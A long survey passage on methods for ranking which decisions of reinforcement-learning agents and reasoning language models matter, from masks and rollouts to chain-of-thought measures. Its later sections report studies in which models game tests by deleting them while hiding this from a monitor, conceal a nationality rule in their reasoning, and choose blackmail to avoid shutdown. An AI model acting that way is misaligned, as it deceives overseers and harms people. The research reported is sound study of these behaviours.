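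For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, which cut the number of tests up to fivefold. This version can miss unsafe behaviour, because a group passes if all its tested states pass.

The same procedure works with expected reward in place of safety. On a street map of part of Barcelona, it identified several choices at crossings that kept an agent from reaching its destination in time. The estimates can also bound a decision's contribution. The policy's true action-values lie between the pessimistic and optimistic estimates, so the contribution is at least the pessimistic estimate for the policy's action minus the optimistic estimate for the comparison action. It is at most the optimistic estimate for the policy's action minus the pessimistic estimate for the comparison action. When these two limits are equal,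 the contribution is known exactly without any rollouts.

These safety guarantees apply to the model and may not hold in the real environment if the model leaves out something that affects the outcome, as the model of sepsis patients left out glucose. The procedure also requires a deterministic policy and a state space small enough for the calculations.

### A second network that replaces actions

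Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, need neither action-values nor a model, only a simulator and the ability to query the policy. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and decides whether the policy keeps control. If it does not, the agent takes a random action other than the policy's own. The original policy stays fixed, and from the mask's side it is just part of the environment. The aim is to replace actions without changing the return:

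$$\min_\theta \big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi)\big| \quad \text{while replacing at least a share } c \text{ of actions}$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected return from the start, $\pi$ is the original policy, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with the mask applied. Without the second condition, a mask that never replaced anything would be a perfect solution. In training, a bonus for each replacement takes the place of this condition.

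The trained mask gives each state a probability that the action there will be replaced. A step's importance is one minus this probability, so an action that the mask almost never replaces scores close to 1. The score isn't in units of reward, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a step adds three times as much reward as one with a score of 0.3.

In Pong, the mask kept the policy's actions while the ball approached the agent's paddle and replaced them while the ball moved away. In a game of StarCraft II, it kept the early building decisions and replaced the last few commands, because the agent's army would have destroyed the remaining buildings without them.

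Across ten games, the return with the mask applied differed from the original by 5% on average and 15% at most. The mask's scores at idle steps may be less meaningful than this suggests, because the listed settings give the replacement bonus a weight of zero in five of the ten games. In those games, training still favors keeping actions that matter but does not reward replacing the others, so the scores of idle steps probably depend on how the mask was initialized. Cheng and colleagues varied the weight in two games and found that their main accuracy measure changed little.

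That measure is a fidelity score. For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of steps within the top-ranked 10% to 40%. They replay the episode to the start of that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and then let the policy continue. If the return changes by a fraction $p_d$ of the largest possible change, and the run covers a fraction $p_l$ of the episode, the score is

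$$\log p_d - \log p_l$$

For instance, if random actions over 5% of an episode change the return by half the maximum, the score is log 10, or 2.3. StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games. Both the test and StateMask's training replace actions with random ones, so the test may favour StateMask over methods that never do this.

The researchers also attacked the agent at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table gives the resulting drop in win rate, in percentage points. The first column is for ranking steps by the estimated value of the state, and the second is for ranking them by best minus average.

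| Game | State value | Best − average | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Breakthrough | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| StarCraft II | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

StateMask did much better in Pong and Breakthrough, but its lead was small in some of the other games. In Kick-And-Defend, it tied with the best-minus-average method. When the attack covered 30% of steps, all three methods also tied in You-Shall-Not-Pass and StarCraft II.

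Cheng and colleagues cite Amir and Amir's work for the state-value column, but the column doesn't test Amir and Amir's score, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. A state's value measures how well the agent is doing, not whether its next action matters. For example, an agent that is certain to win has a high state value however it moves. These results therefore don't show that Amir and Amir's score performs badly.

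Even the comparison with best minus average partly reflects how well the values were estimated. Several agents had no network for action-values, so the researchers had to approximate those values. They also suggest that value networks tend to give similar numbers for neighbouring states, which makes it hard to rank the steps within an episode.

Value gaps may also rank steps poorly in games where the policy recovers from a single error. In CartPole, an attack on the steps with the largest gaps lowered the reward by only 0.5 points, compared with 128 for StateMask. If a good policy can correct almost any single wrong push, the true gaps are tiny at every step and their estimated order is mostly noise. A mask replaces many actions in the same episode, so training it can reveal stretches of play where the policy's actions matter together.

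A mask's score for an action therefore also depends on which other actions the mask replaces. A good mask has to keep both pickups at the two-lock door but only one at the one-key door, where a bonus for replacements will lead it to replace the other. Which one it keeps depends on chance in training, so two equally useful decisions can get opposite scores. A user could notice this by training several masks with different random seeds.

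Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can also miss decisions whose effects cancel out. Suppose one decision raises the return by 0.3 compared with a random action, and a later mistake in the episode lowers it by 0.3. Replacing both with random actions leaves the return unchanged, so the mask can mark both as unimportant.

They also asked 41 people which method's highlighted steps best matched their intuition about the Kick-And-Defend agents. StateMask got 71% of the votes for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. This question is a poor test for odd-looking decisions because a method might well lose votes for correctly highlighting a strange but vital move.

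### Paying to depart from a default

The best-minus-average column comes from work on lazy-MDPs by Jacq and colleagues (2022). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment. In a lazy-MDP, the agent can let a default policy act at no cost, or pay a fee to choose an action itself. It gains by taking over only where

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{default}}\big[Q(s,a')\big] > \text{fee}$$

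The left side is called the lazy gap. Suppose the default is random and the action-values in the table of states already account for later fees. At a fee of 0.1, the agent takes over in B and C and leaves A and D to the random default. At 0.5, it also leaves C to the default, because the gap there is only 0.45. So the fee sets an explicit threshold, in units of reward, for what counts as idle.

A mask and a lazy agent both divide an episode into steps where control matters and steps where it doesn't. The mask does this for an existing policy, whereas the lazy agent learns a new policy through training that discourages unnecessary decisions. An agent trained this way would probably never develop the triple left turn on the lava floor, unless the default made it. This helps anyone who still has to train a policy and wants it to be easy to follow. But it doesn't explain an odd habit in an existing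 policy, because the new policy may solve the task differently.

### Using the scores to improve a policy

If a mask finds the steps that the outcome depends on, those steps may be good places to practise. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) continue a policy's training from a mixture of starting points. Some episodes start in the usual way. For the others, the program first runs the policy, then starts the episode from the step with the highest mask score. The agent also gets a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, to encourage it to explore.

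RICE also trains the mask more simply. The mask maximises the return, rather than keeping it the same, and earns a bonus for each replacement. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, and RICE reports similar fidelity.

The change depends on the assumption that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's choice. For a deterministic policy, this means that no decision has a negative contribution compared with a random action. Replacing actions with random ones then cannot raise the expected return, so a mask that maximises the return also brings it as close as possible to the original return.

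The assumption fails on the lava floor. At the first of the policy's three left turns in the top row, turning left brings 0.874, turning right brings 0.892, and going forward into the wall, which wastes a step, brings 0.865. A random action therefore averages 0.877, slightly more than the policy's left turn.

A mask that maximises the return will replace a bad decision, because doing so raises the return, and will then give that decision a low importance score. Larger mistakes make this problem worse. The supplement to StateMask reports a test of this kind of mask on weak policies in four games. Its explanations were less faithful because it ignored steps that made the agent fail. In Breakthrough, the return with the mask applied differed from the original by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask. RICE is meant for policies that still need improvement, which are the most likely to break the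 assumption.

The scores were still useful for choosing which states to restart training from. The next table compares restarts from the top-scored states with restarts from random states, using the same training method. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Before | Random states | Top-scored states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
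| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |

The choice of states made a clear difference in driving and network defence. For the two walking robots, most of the improvement did not depend on that choice. The malware results varied by 7 to 9 points between runs, so the difference there is less certain.

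Training the policy only at the critical steps can make it worse. In driving, this lowered the score from 10.3 to 7.6, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting to those states. The method also fails if the original policy rarely reaches the states that a good policy would visit, since the mask can score only visited states.

They also point out that a critical state may be one where the policy already acts perfectly, so the agent has little to learn there. This is again the difference between stakes and merit. CARL trained a language model on far fewer actions without losing accuracy. It reverses Huang and colleagues' rule by updating the policy where its entropy is high. In state B, a policy that gives the right action 99% probability can't improve much, however dangerous the alternatives are. High entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to where training might help, but a poor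 way to identify which of a finished policy's decisions earn its reward.

### Predicting the return from recorded episodes

An approach from 2021 doesn't replace any actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, record a policy's episodes and train a model to predict each episode's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent network first turns every step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that lets similar inputs have similar outputs, then reduces each step to a single number, taking account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The last stage is a linear regression:

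$$\text{predicted reward} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the number for step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ gives the step's importance. In the basic version the weights are the same for all episodes, so step 40 gets the same importance whether the agent is winning or losing. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add steps that are strongly correlated with the important ones, or use another small network to set the weights for each episode.

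The method needs only recordings, so it is useful when nobody can run the policy again. But a step can predict the reward without producing it. Suppose an agent spends half its episodes on an easy floor, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and half on a hard floor, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Only on the easy floor, the policy also spins once at the start, which has no effect on what follows. In the recordings, episodes with a spin succeed 90% of the time and episodes without one 30% of the time, so including the spin improves a model's predictions of success. A user who reads the model's weights as contributions will credit the spin with 60 percentage points.

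If a coin toss decides whether the agent spins, this difference disappears. Episodes with and without a spin are then both split evenly between the easy and hard floors, so both succeed 60% of the time.

Giving the model the type of floor as an input doesn't fully solve the problem, because a deterministic policy always spins on one floor and never on the other. Late steps are also good predictors whether or not they contribute, because the outcome may already be visible. Once the ball in Pong has passed the agent's paddle, the image shows that the point is lost, but no action can change that.

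EDGE's results were uneven in the attack test with 10% of steps. Attacking the steps it ranked highest lowered the win rate by 63 points in Pong, compared with 36 for best minus average, but by only 0.25 points in the card game DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues think EDGE has trouble with long episodes. It may also have ranked steps highly that accompany success without causing it, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

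### Adding random shifts to the actions

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also learn a model that relates whole episodes to their total reward, but they disturb the policy while collecting the data. Their tasks have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. At each step, they add a small random shift $\delta A_t$ to the policy's action before the agent carries it out.

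The shifts don't depend on the state, the difficulty of the episode or each other. If the total reward $Y$ tends to be higher when the shift at step $t$ is positive, the shift must be the reason, apart from chance. Even a simple regression slope then has a causal meaning:

$$\beta_t = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\delta A_t,\, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\delta A_t)}$$

A positive slope means that increasing the action slightly at that step would raise the average reward. Unlike a gap score, the slope has a direction, so it can show both that the policy is making a mistake and how to correct it. However, the slope is zero if a small shift in either direction does equal harm. For example, steering through a bend may be vital, but its slope will be near zero if the driver is already steering almost perfectly.

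Kekić and colleagues use a more flexible model that can represent curves like this. It calculates one number, $Z$, the high-level cause, from an episode's states and actions, and another, $J$, from all the shifts. These numbers form a simple model in which the reward is a linear function of $Z$ plus noise, and the shifts affect the reward only by changing $Z$ by $J$. Training adjusts how $Z$ and $J$ are calculated until the simple model responds to shifts in nearly the same way as the real episodes. Both numbers are sums of separate terms for each variable and time step, so a user can plot which torques or positions, at which moments, go with a higher reward.

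They applied it to a pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance. The task is symmetrical, but the summary for one policy showed that it did better starting at the bottom right and swinging clockwise than starting at the bottom left and swinging anticlockwise. For another policy, the summary indicated that a more negative torque late in the episode would help. They checked the episodes and found that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then drove it through a full turn to get it back up.

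In a simulation of a robot arm that plays table tennis, the summary associated high reward with swinging back before the ball arrived, and low reward with swinging forward too early. It also suggested that balls were harder to return when they were far out to the side or bounced close to the net, which was consistent with the positions of 400 missed balls.

Randomisation supports some of these findings more than others. The advice about torque comes from the shifts, which the researchers chose at random. They did not randomise the flight of the ball or the pendulum's position during an episode, so those parts of the summary depend more on the model being right. They prove that the summary is unique, apart from its scale and zero point, if an exact one exists and the noise in each variable is additive. A real control task may not meet these conditions.

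The measured effects are also those of a slightly disturbed policy, because every action in the episode is shifted. Mutant runs have a more severe form of this problem. Small shifts can miss the importance of a decision if only a very different action, such as turning back instead of going on, would reveal it. They also have no direct equivalent when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. For such tasks, Kekić and colleagues suggest disturbing the numbers from which the policy draws its choice. In their main experiments, they look for patterns and faults in a policy's behaviour and do not compare the accuracy of the summaries with that of StateMask's scores.

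## Strange and unused reasoning text in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Many language models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers, without scoring the reasoning text separately. Here the model is the policy, the question plus the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text (a word, a sentence or a paragraph) is the action. A sentence contributes to the reward if the model would have been less likely to answer correctly after writing something else at that point.

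Rollouts are easy in this setting because a researcher only has to give the model the question and the first part of its text, then let it continue. Unlike the Sokoban agent, a standard language model has no separate memory to restore, because it recomputes its internal state from the text.

Readers can't reliably judge whether reasoning text contributed to a model's answer by how much sense it makes, because gibberish can help and a clear calculation can go unused. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots, which contain no information about the problem, worked in place of readable reasoning. Like the Sokoban agent's circles, the dots may just give the network more time to compute.

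### Text that looks like gibberish

Reasoning text from OpenAI's o3 model contains phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". To measure how common such text is, a researcher in 2025 gave hard science questions to 14 models, ten of them trained to reason. Another language model graded how illegible their text was. Every reasoning model except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, but they always followed it with a legible answer. Illegible passages were more common late in the text and on harder questions.

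There are at least three explanations, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | If the model has to answer without the strange text | Compared with legible reasoning on the same question |
|---|---|---|
| An accident of unstable training | Accuracy stays the same | No better |
| Leftover text that says nothing but still serves as a cue | Accuracy falls | No better |
| A useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | Better |

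The researcher tested the first prediction on QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, by cutting off its reasoning text where it became illegible and making it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%, and the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. These figures are consistent if both are relative changes and accuracy fell from about 40% to about 19%.

This is evidence against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the cut also removed everything after the first illegible passage, including any legible reasoning. A model that has to stop halfway through a hard problem will often get it wrong, even if its reasoning up to then was legible.

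In the other comparison, QwQ answered each question 100 times. The average correlation between legibility and success was only 0.06, so strange text did not go with better answers. This counts against the idea that the strange text is a useful shorthand, though not decisively, because a benefit could be hidden if QwQ writes strangely mostly in runs that are already going badly. The researcher thought leftover text was the most likely explanation.

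### The same model from another provider

Some of the strangest text may have come from how the hosting company ran the model. The original test sent its DeepSeek-R1 requests to Targon. Another researcher repeated that part of the test through a different host, Novita, with 100 questions and three answers to each.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Original run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
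| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. About a fifth of the original texts scored 7 or more for illegibility, while none in the rerun scored above 5. On the questions where the original text averaged at least 7, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun.

The simplest explanation is that the first company was running a damaged version of the model. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so there is no official version to compare with. But the rerun gave better answers, so it is unlikely to have been the faulty one. It is worth checking that a policy is running as its developers intended before asking what an odd-looking decision is for.

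The first researcher accepted that a bad setup had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. The QwQ tests may still hold, but the researcher was not confident that they were unaffected. The researcher also pointed out that strange text might help a model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it could have written instead. The text's contribution therefore depends on the comparison action. It might be large compared with stopping, but zero or negative compared with legible reasoning. The rerun is evidence only about the second comparison.

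*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing such text with open models. It also raises doubts about using a language model to grade the text, because different graders give different scores and a grader may give a lower score for Chinese words that make sense in context.

Other researchers have produced strange text on purpose by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths while making it choose unlikely words more often than usual. Odd words spread through its text, but accuracy stayed level or rose, and the reasoning between the odd words was complete and readable. An accident of training seems the best explanation for these words, although the researchers judged this by reading the text and did not remove the words to check.

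In another run, they rewarded a model for departing from its original behaviour. The model solved the problem in ordinary language, then printed punctuation marks for hundreds of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). The punctuation didn't improve accuracy, but it earned the extra reward, so whether it was useless depends on which reward one counts.

They also tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model write in shorthand by penalising long answers. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and they found no good examples of text that was both illegible and useful. This is weak evidence about larger models, which might have more capacity to compress their reasoning.

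### Clear text that the answer does not depend on

Readable reasoning text can also go unused. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the fastest of five runners. After its first step, the probability of its eventual answer is already 0.97. The model then takes ten more correct steps to work out the runners' average speeds, and the probability never moves by more than 0.03.

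Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often training produces text like this. Their first measure is the Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. They cut the text after each token, make the model answer there, and record the probability of the answer it gave after its full text:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

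Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of that answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the answer's probability is 0.99 throughout, CIR is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the text and 0.99 afterwards, CIR is about 0.25 with natural logarithms.

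CIR can be low even when part of the text is essential, because it averages over the whole text, including any padding. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.99 after the first tenth of the text and the rest is padding, CIR is only 0.05.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the text. Yu and colleagues remove the answer wherever the text states it, then have another language model follow the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without. The text scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A text can score 1 even if steps are missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

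They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on 40 puzzle, maths and text-processing tasks. CIR fell in 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 in 18 tasks, while sufficiency fell in 17. In an extreme case with another small model, the whole reasoning text for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

To check whether the reasoning was needed, Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write out its reasoning was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the stronger evidence because it does not rely on interrupting a model mid-text. However, it shows only that a model can learn the first group of tasks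 without reasoning text, and a model that learned them with the text may still use it.

By contrast, both measures reliably rose on the harder tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On difficult competition maths, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. In one printed example from the maths run, the task is to find the area between two V-shaped lines, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with the wrong corners, but its area also happens to be 4.5, so the model gets the reward. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate without making the reasoning text more valid.

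Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they showed the model worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and sufficiency had both been near zero, 64 solutions per task raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy, which had levelled off at around 30%, also ended higher.

The other remedy adds CIR or sufficiency to the reward. Adding either one raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Rewarding sufficiency might teach a model just to repeat the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetitions before scoring. Rewarding CIR has a different risk, because a model could raise its score by giving a different answer whenever it is interrupted, without relying any more on the text. The texts did contain more concrete steps after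 this training, which is some reassurance. With either addition, though, the model is rewarded for its reasoning text even when that text doesn't improve the answer.

### Leftovers from training

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers an explanation for reasoning text that doesn't help the model answer, which it compares to a vestigial organ. Training reinforces whatever text comes before a right answer, just as it can reinforce a pointless action in a game. Some of this text may help at first, but the model may later learn to get the answer directly from the question. The text then stays because removing it wouldn't increase the reward.

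*Do models say what they learn?* describes a preliminary experiment that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American in a set of made-up loan applications. The model soon did so 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. When an applicant's yearly expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called this a minor concern if he was Canadian and a sign of high risk if he was an otherwise identical American.

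If the reasoning text is a leftover, the model should be able to follow the nationality rule without it. Andy Arditi, one of the researchers on the loan experiment, tested this by making the trained model answer immediately. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with its original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that did not ask for reasoning. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept between about half and two thirds of its gain over guessing. The essay attributes the shortfall to the unfamiliar format, which is possible but a conjecture.

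The loan researchers had already run another test, with a different result. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, kept the reasoning unchanged, changed the applicant's nationality and had the model give a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all of them should have changed if the reasoning had no effect on them.

The two results are compatible. Nationality affects what the model writes, and that text largely determines the recommendation. Without the text, the model can still go directly from nationality to the recommendation, though less reliably. The two routes back each other up, like the two keys at the one-key door. "Vestigial" is therefore too strong a word for the text, because the model uses it when it is there, even though the model could often do without it.

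The loan study also examined when training makes a model state its real criterion, using additional rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income. Models tended to cite the attribute more often after training if citing it had been associated with correct answers beforehand, and less often otherwise. The changes were modest and the study tested few rules, but the pattern is what the essay's account of training predicts.

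The essay's account of another case is more speculative. OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised any mention of cheating, the model wrote a long attempt at a real solution and then deleted the tests anyway. The essay suggests that the attempt is left over from when the model was trying to solve the problem. It reports no experiment on whether the model still cheats when the attempt is removed.

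One commenter doubts that useless text would survive a length penalty. The essay's writer agrees that such a penalty would probably remove the text, but warns that it might also lead models to hide reasoning in fewer words.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used rollouts to find the sentences that change a model's answer. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions average 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it.

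The runs that start before the sentence $S_i$ begin with a new sentence $T_i$. Often this means the same thing, which says little about what would have happened without $S_i$. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the runs in which the two sentences differ in meaning, as measured by another network:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

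$A'$ is the final answer in the runs with a different sentence, and $A$ is the final answer in the runs that keep $S_i$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when both sets of runs give the same distribution of answers. The comparison action is thus another sentence that the model could plausibly have written. The advantage shrinks as a policy gives an action higher probability, and leaving out sentences with the same meaning also helps with this weakness. But if the model nearly always writes the same thing, there are few different sentences to compare.

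Unlike a contribution, this importance has no sign. A sentence that moves the model from the right answer to a wrong one can score as high as a sentence that moves it from a wrong answer to the right one. A sentence that only replaces one wrong answer with another can score as high too.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the success rate of the rollouts rises sharply there. The conversion eventually leads to the right answer, which is 19 because the first digit needs only three bits.

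Bogdan and colleagues also tried the older method of stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer. By that measure, calculations matter most, and sentence 13 seems to do nothing. The study covered only ten problems and one model, which is a small basis for general claims about kinds of sentence, but the disagreement between the two methods is easy to explain.

### Why deleting, truncating and resampling disagree

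Take a made-up text with three sentences, namely a plan, a calculation and a statement of the result. Rollouts succeed 40% of the time before the plan and 95% of the time after it, because the model then almost always calculates correctly. If the model has to answer at once, it is right 5% of the time until it has done the calculation and 95% of the time afterwards. The table shows each sentence's effect, in percentage points:

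| | Delete the sentence and keep the rest | Make the model answer just before and just after it | Run the model on from just before and just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Calculation | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Statement of the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting either the plan or the calculation changes nothing, because the calculation remains when the plan is deleted, and the sentence after the calculation repeats its result. Forced answers point to the calculation as the important step because they show when the information needed for the answer arrives. Rollouts show where the outcome was still open, which points to the plan instead.

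Real reasoning text is very repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from deleting single steps or replacing them with filler. The model could recover the answer from other steps even when the missing one was important, so the researchers removed groups of steps instead.

Resampling has a similar problem, because the model may write the removed idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures how many resamples it takes before an idea stops reappearing, then compares the original outcomes with those of runs in which it never reappears.

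In one scenario, a model acting as an office assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some of the reasoning texts contain sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". This idea disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and its absence had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader would probably take the idea as the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

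The result for plans is less certain than it looks, because keeping only the runs in which an idea never returns also selects for whatever else made those runs different. If the model never mentions a blackmail plan during a run, it probably wasn't going to blackmail anyone anyway. This selection would tend to exaggerate an idea's effect, so the near-zero result for self-preservation is more convincing.

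Macar and colleagues also compared ways of adding a sentence, such as one that expresses doubt or raises an ethical objection. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other texts had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail entirely. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit what it had been writing. An experiment that inserts researcher-written sentences can therefore make it seem that reasoning text does not affect the model's behavior when it does.

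### Whether a reader can pick out the steps that matter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran 50 rollouts from every step (paragraph) of thousands of maths solutions by Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the probability that the model will end with the answer it originally gave. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed this probability by more than 0.1. For the smallest model, with its long-reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

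Two steps from one solution show that a step's wording reveals little about its effect. In both, the model writes that it may have made an error and should check, first about its understanding of the problem and later about the position of a point. The first step had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps by reading the solutions. On the ranking score they used, random guessing would get about 0.02 and a perfect judge only about 0.5 to 0.64, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The best judge without special training got about a ninth of the perfect judge's score. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with a right one. Part of the difference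 may be that many wrong answers first appear in the final step, which is easy to spot.

A necessary step can have a small advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression piece by piece and would do so correctly from any point. Each step is necessary for the answer but has an advantage of zero, as does any action that a policy is certain to take. The 2% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model could skip the other 98%.

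The same caution applies to Du and colleagues' finding about what makes models better at maths. When the smallest model's long-reasoning mode was turned on, the share of its solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the rollouts from the first step include all the reasoning that follows, so a high success rate may only mean that the model reasons reliably.

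### Letting the model stop early

Researchers can test whether a model needs all of its reasoning text by stopping it early and comparing accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models from several families often settle on their final answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the text by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

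Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained a probe to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity, and used another language model to judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often identify the answer from the start, long before the other model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved as the text went on.

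This gap shows that the text has not yet revealed the answer, but not whether the model still needs the text. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping each model once the probe was confident. Accuracy stayed similar with 80% less text on the recall questions and 30% less on the science questions. The amount of unused text therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are for the model.

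Phrases in which a model changes its mind appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. These phrases therefore seem to indicate that the answer was in doubt, rather than being mere mannerisms. The results were inconsistent on whether the shift happens at the phrase itself, so a "wait" is better evidence about the response as a whole than about the sentence it appears in.

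## Testing whether an importance ranking is right

Stopping a language model early directly tests the claim that it no longer needs the rest of its text. A ranking of a policy's decisions contains hundreds of such claims, and researchers can rarely check them all. They use indirect tests instead, each of which measures something slightly different from whether the ranking is right.

### Why there is usually no answer key

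An answer key for an importance ranking would list how much each decision truly contributes to the reward. Pouget and colleagues consider a precise ranking intractable for all but very simple policies, because outcomes are partly random, the effects of actions depend on one another, and there are too many states. The key would also differ depending on which alternative action each decision is compared with.

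*ATLaS* (2025) shows how an approximate answer key can go wrong. It trains language model agents on only the steps that another language model selects as critical. To check these selections, the researchers used rollouts to estimate the value at each step and marked the steps where it jumped. With few rollouts, the estimates were often 0 for the early steps and 1 for the later ones, so only a few steps could stand out. Rollouts were impossible in some environments, which set a new random goal at every reset, and took too much computation on long tasks. On the two tasks they could test, agents trained on either selection did about equally well. This is little evidence that either selection is accurate, since two quite different selections can be equally good training material.

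### What a pruned policy proves

Pouget and colleagues, and later Levin and Chockler, judge a ranking by the reward of a pruned policy. If the policy keeps its own actions only in the top-ranked states and still earns most of its reward, they count this in the ranking's favour. The argument relies on four premises:

1. The pruned policy earns its reward because of the decisions it keeps.
2. The decisions it drops add little.
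3. The decisions it keeps add a lot.
4. A more accurate ranking produces a better pruned policy.

The first premise would be false if the comparison action could earn most of the reward by itself. The random ranking is a good control for this because it uses the same comparison action. It usually requires restoring far more states, so the comparison action can't explain the difference.

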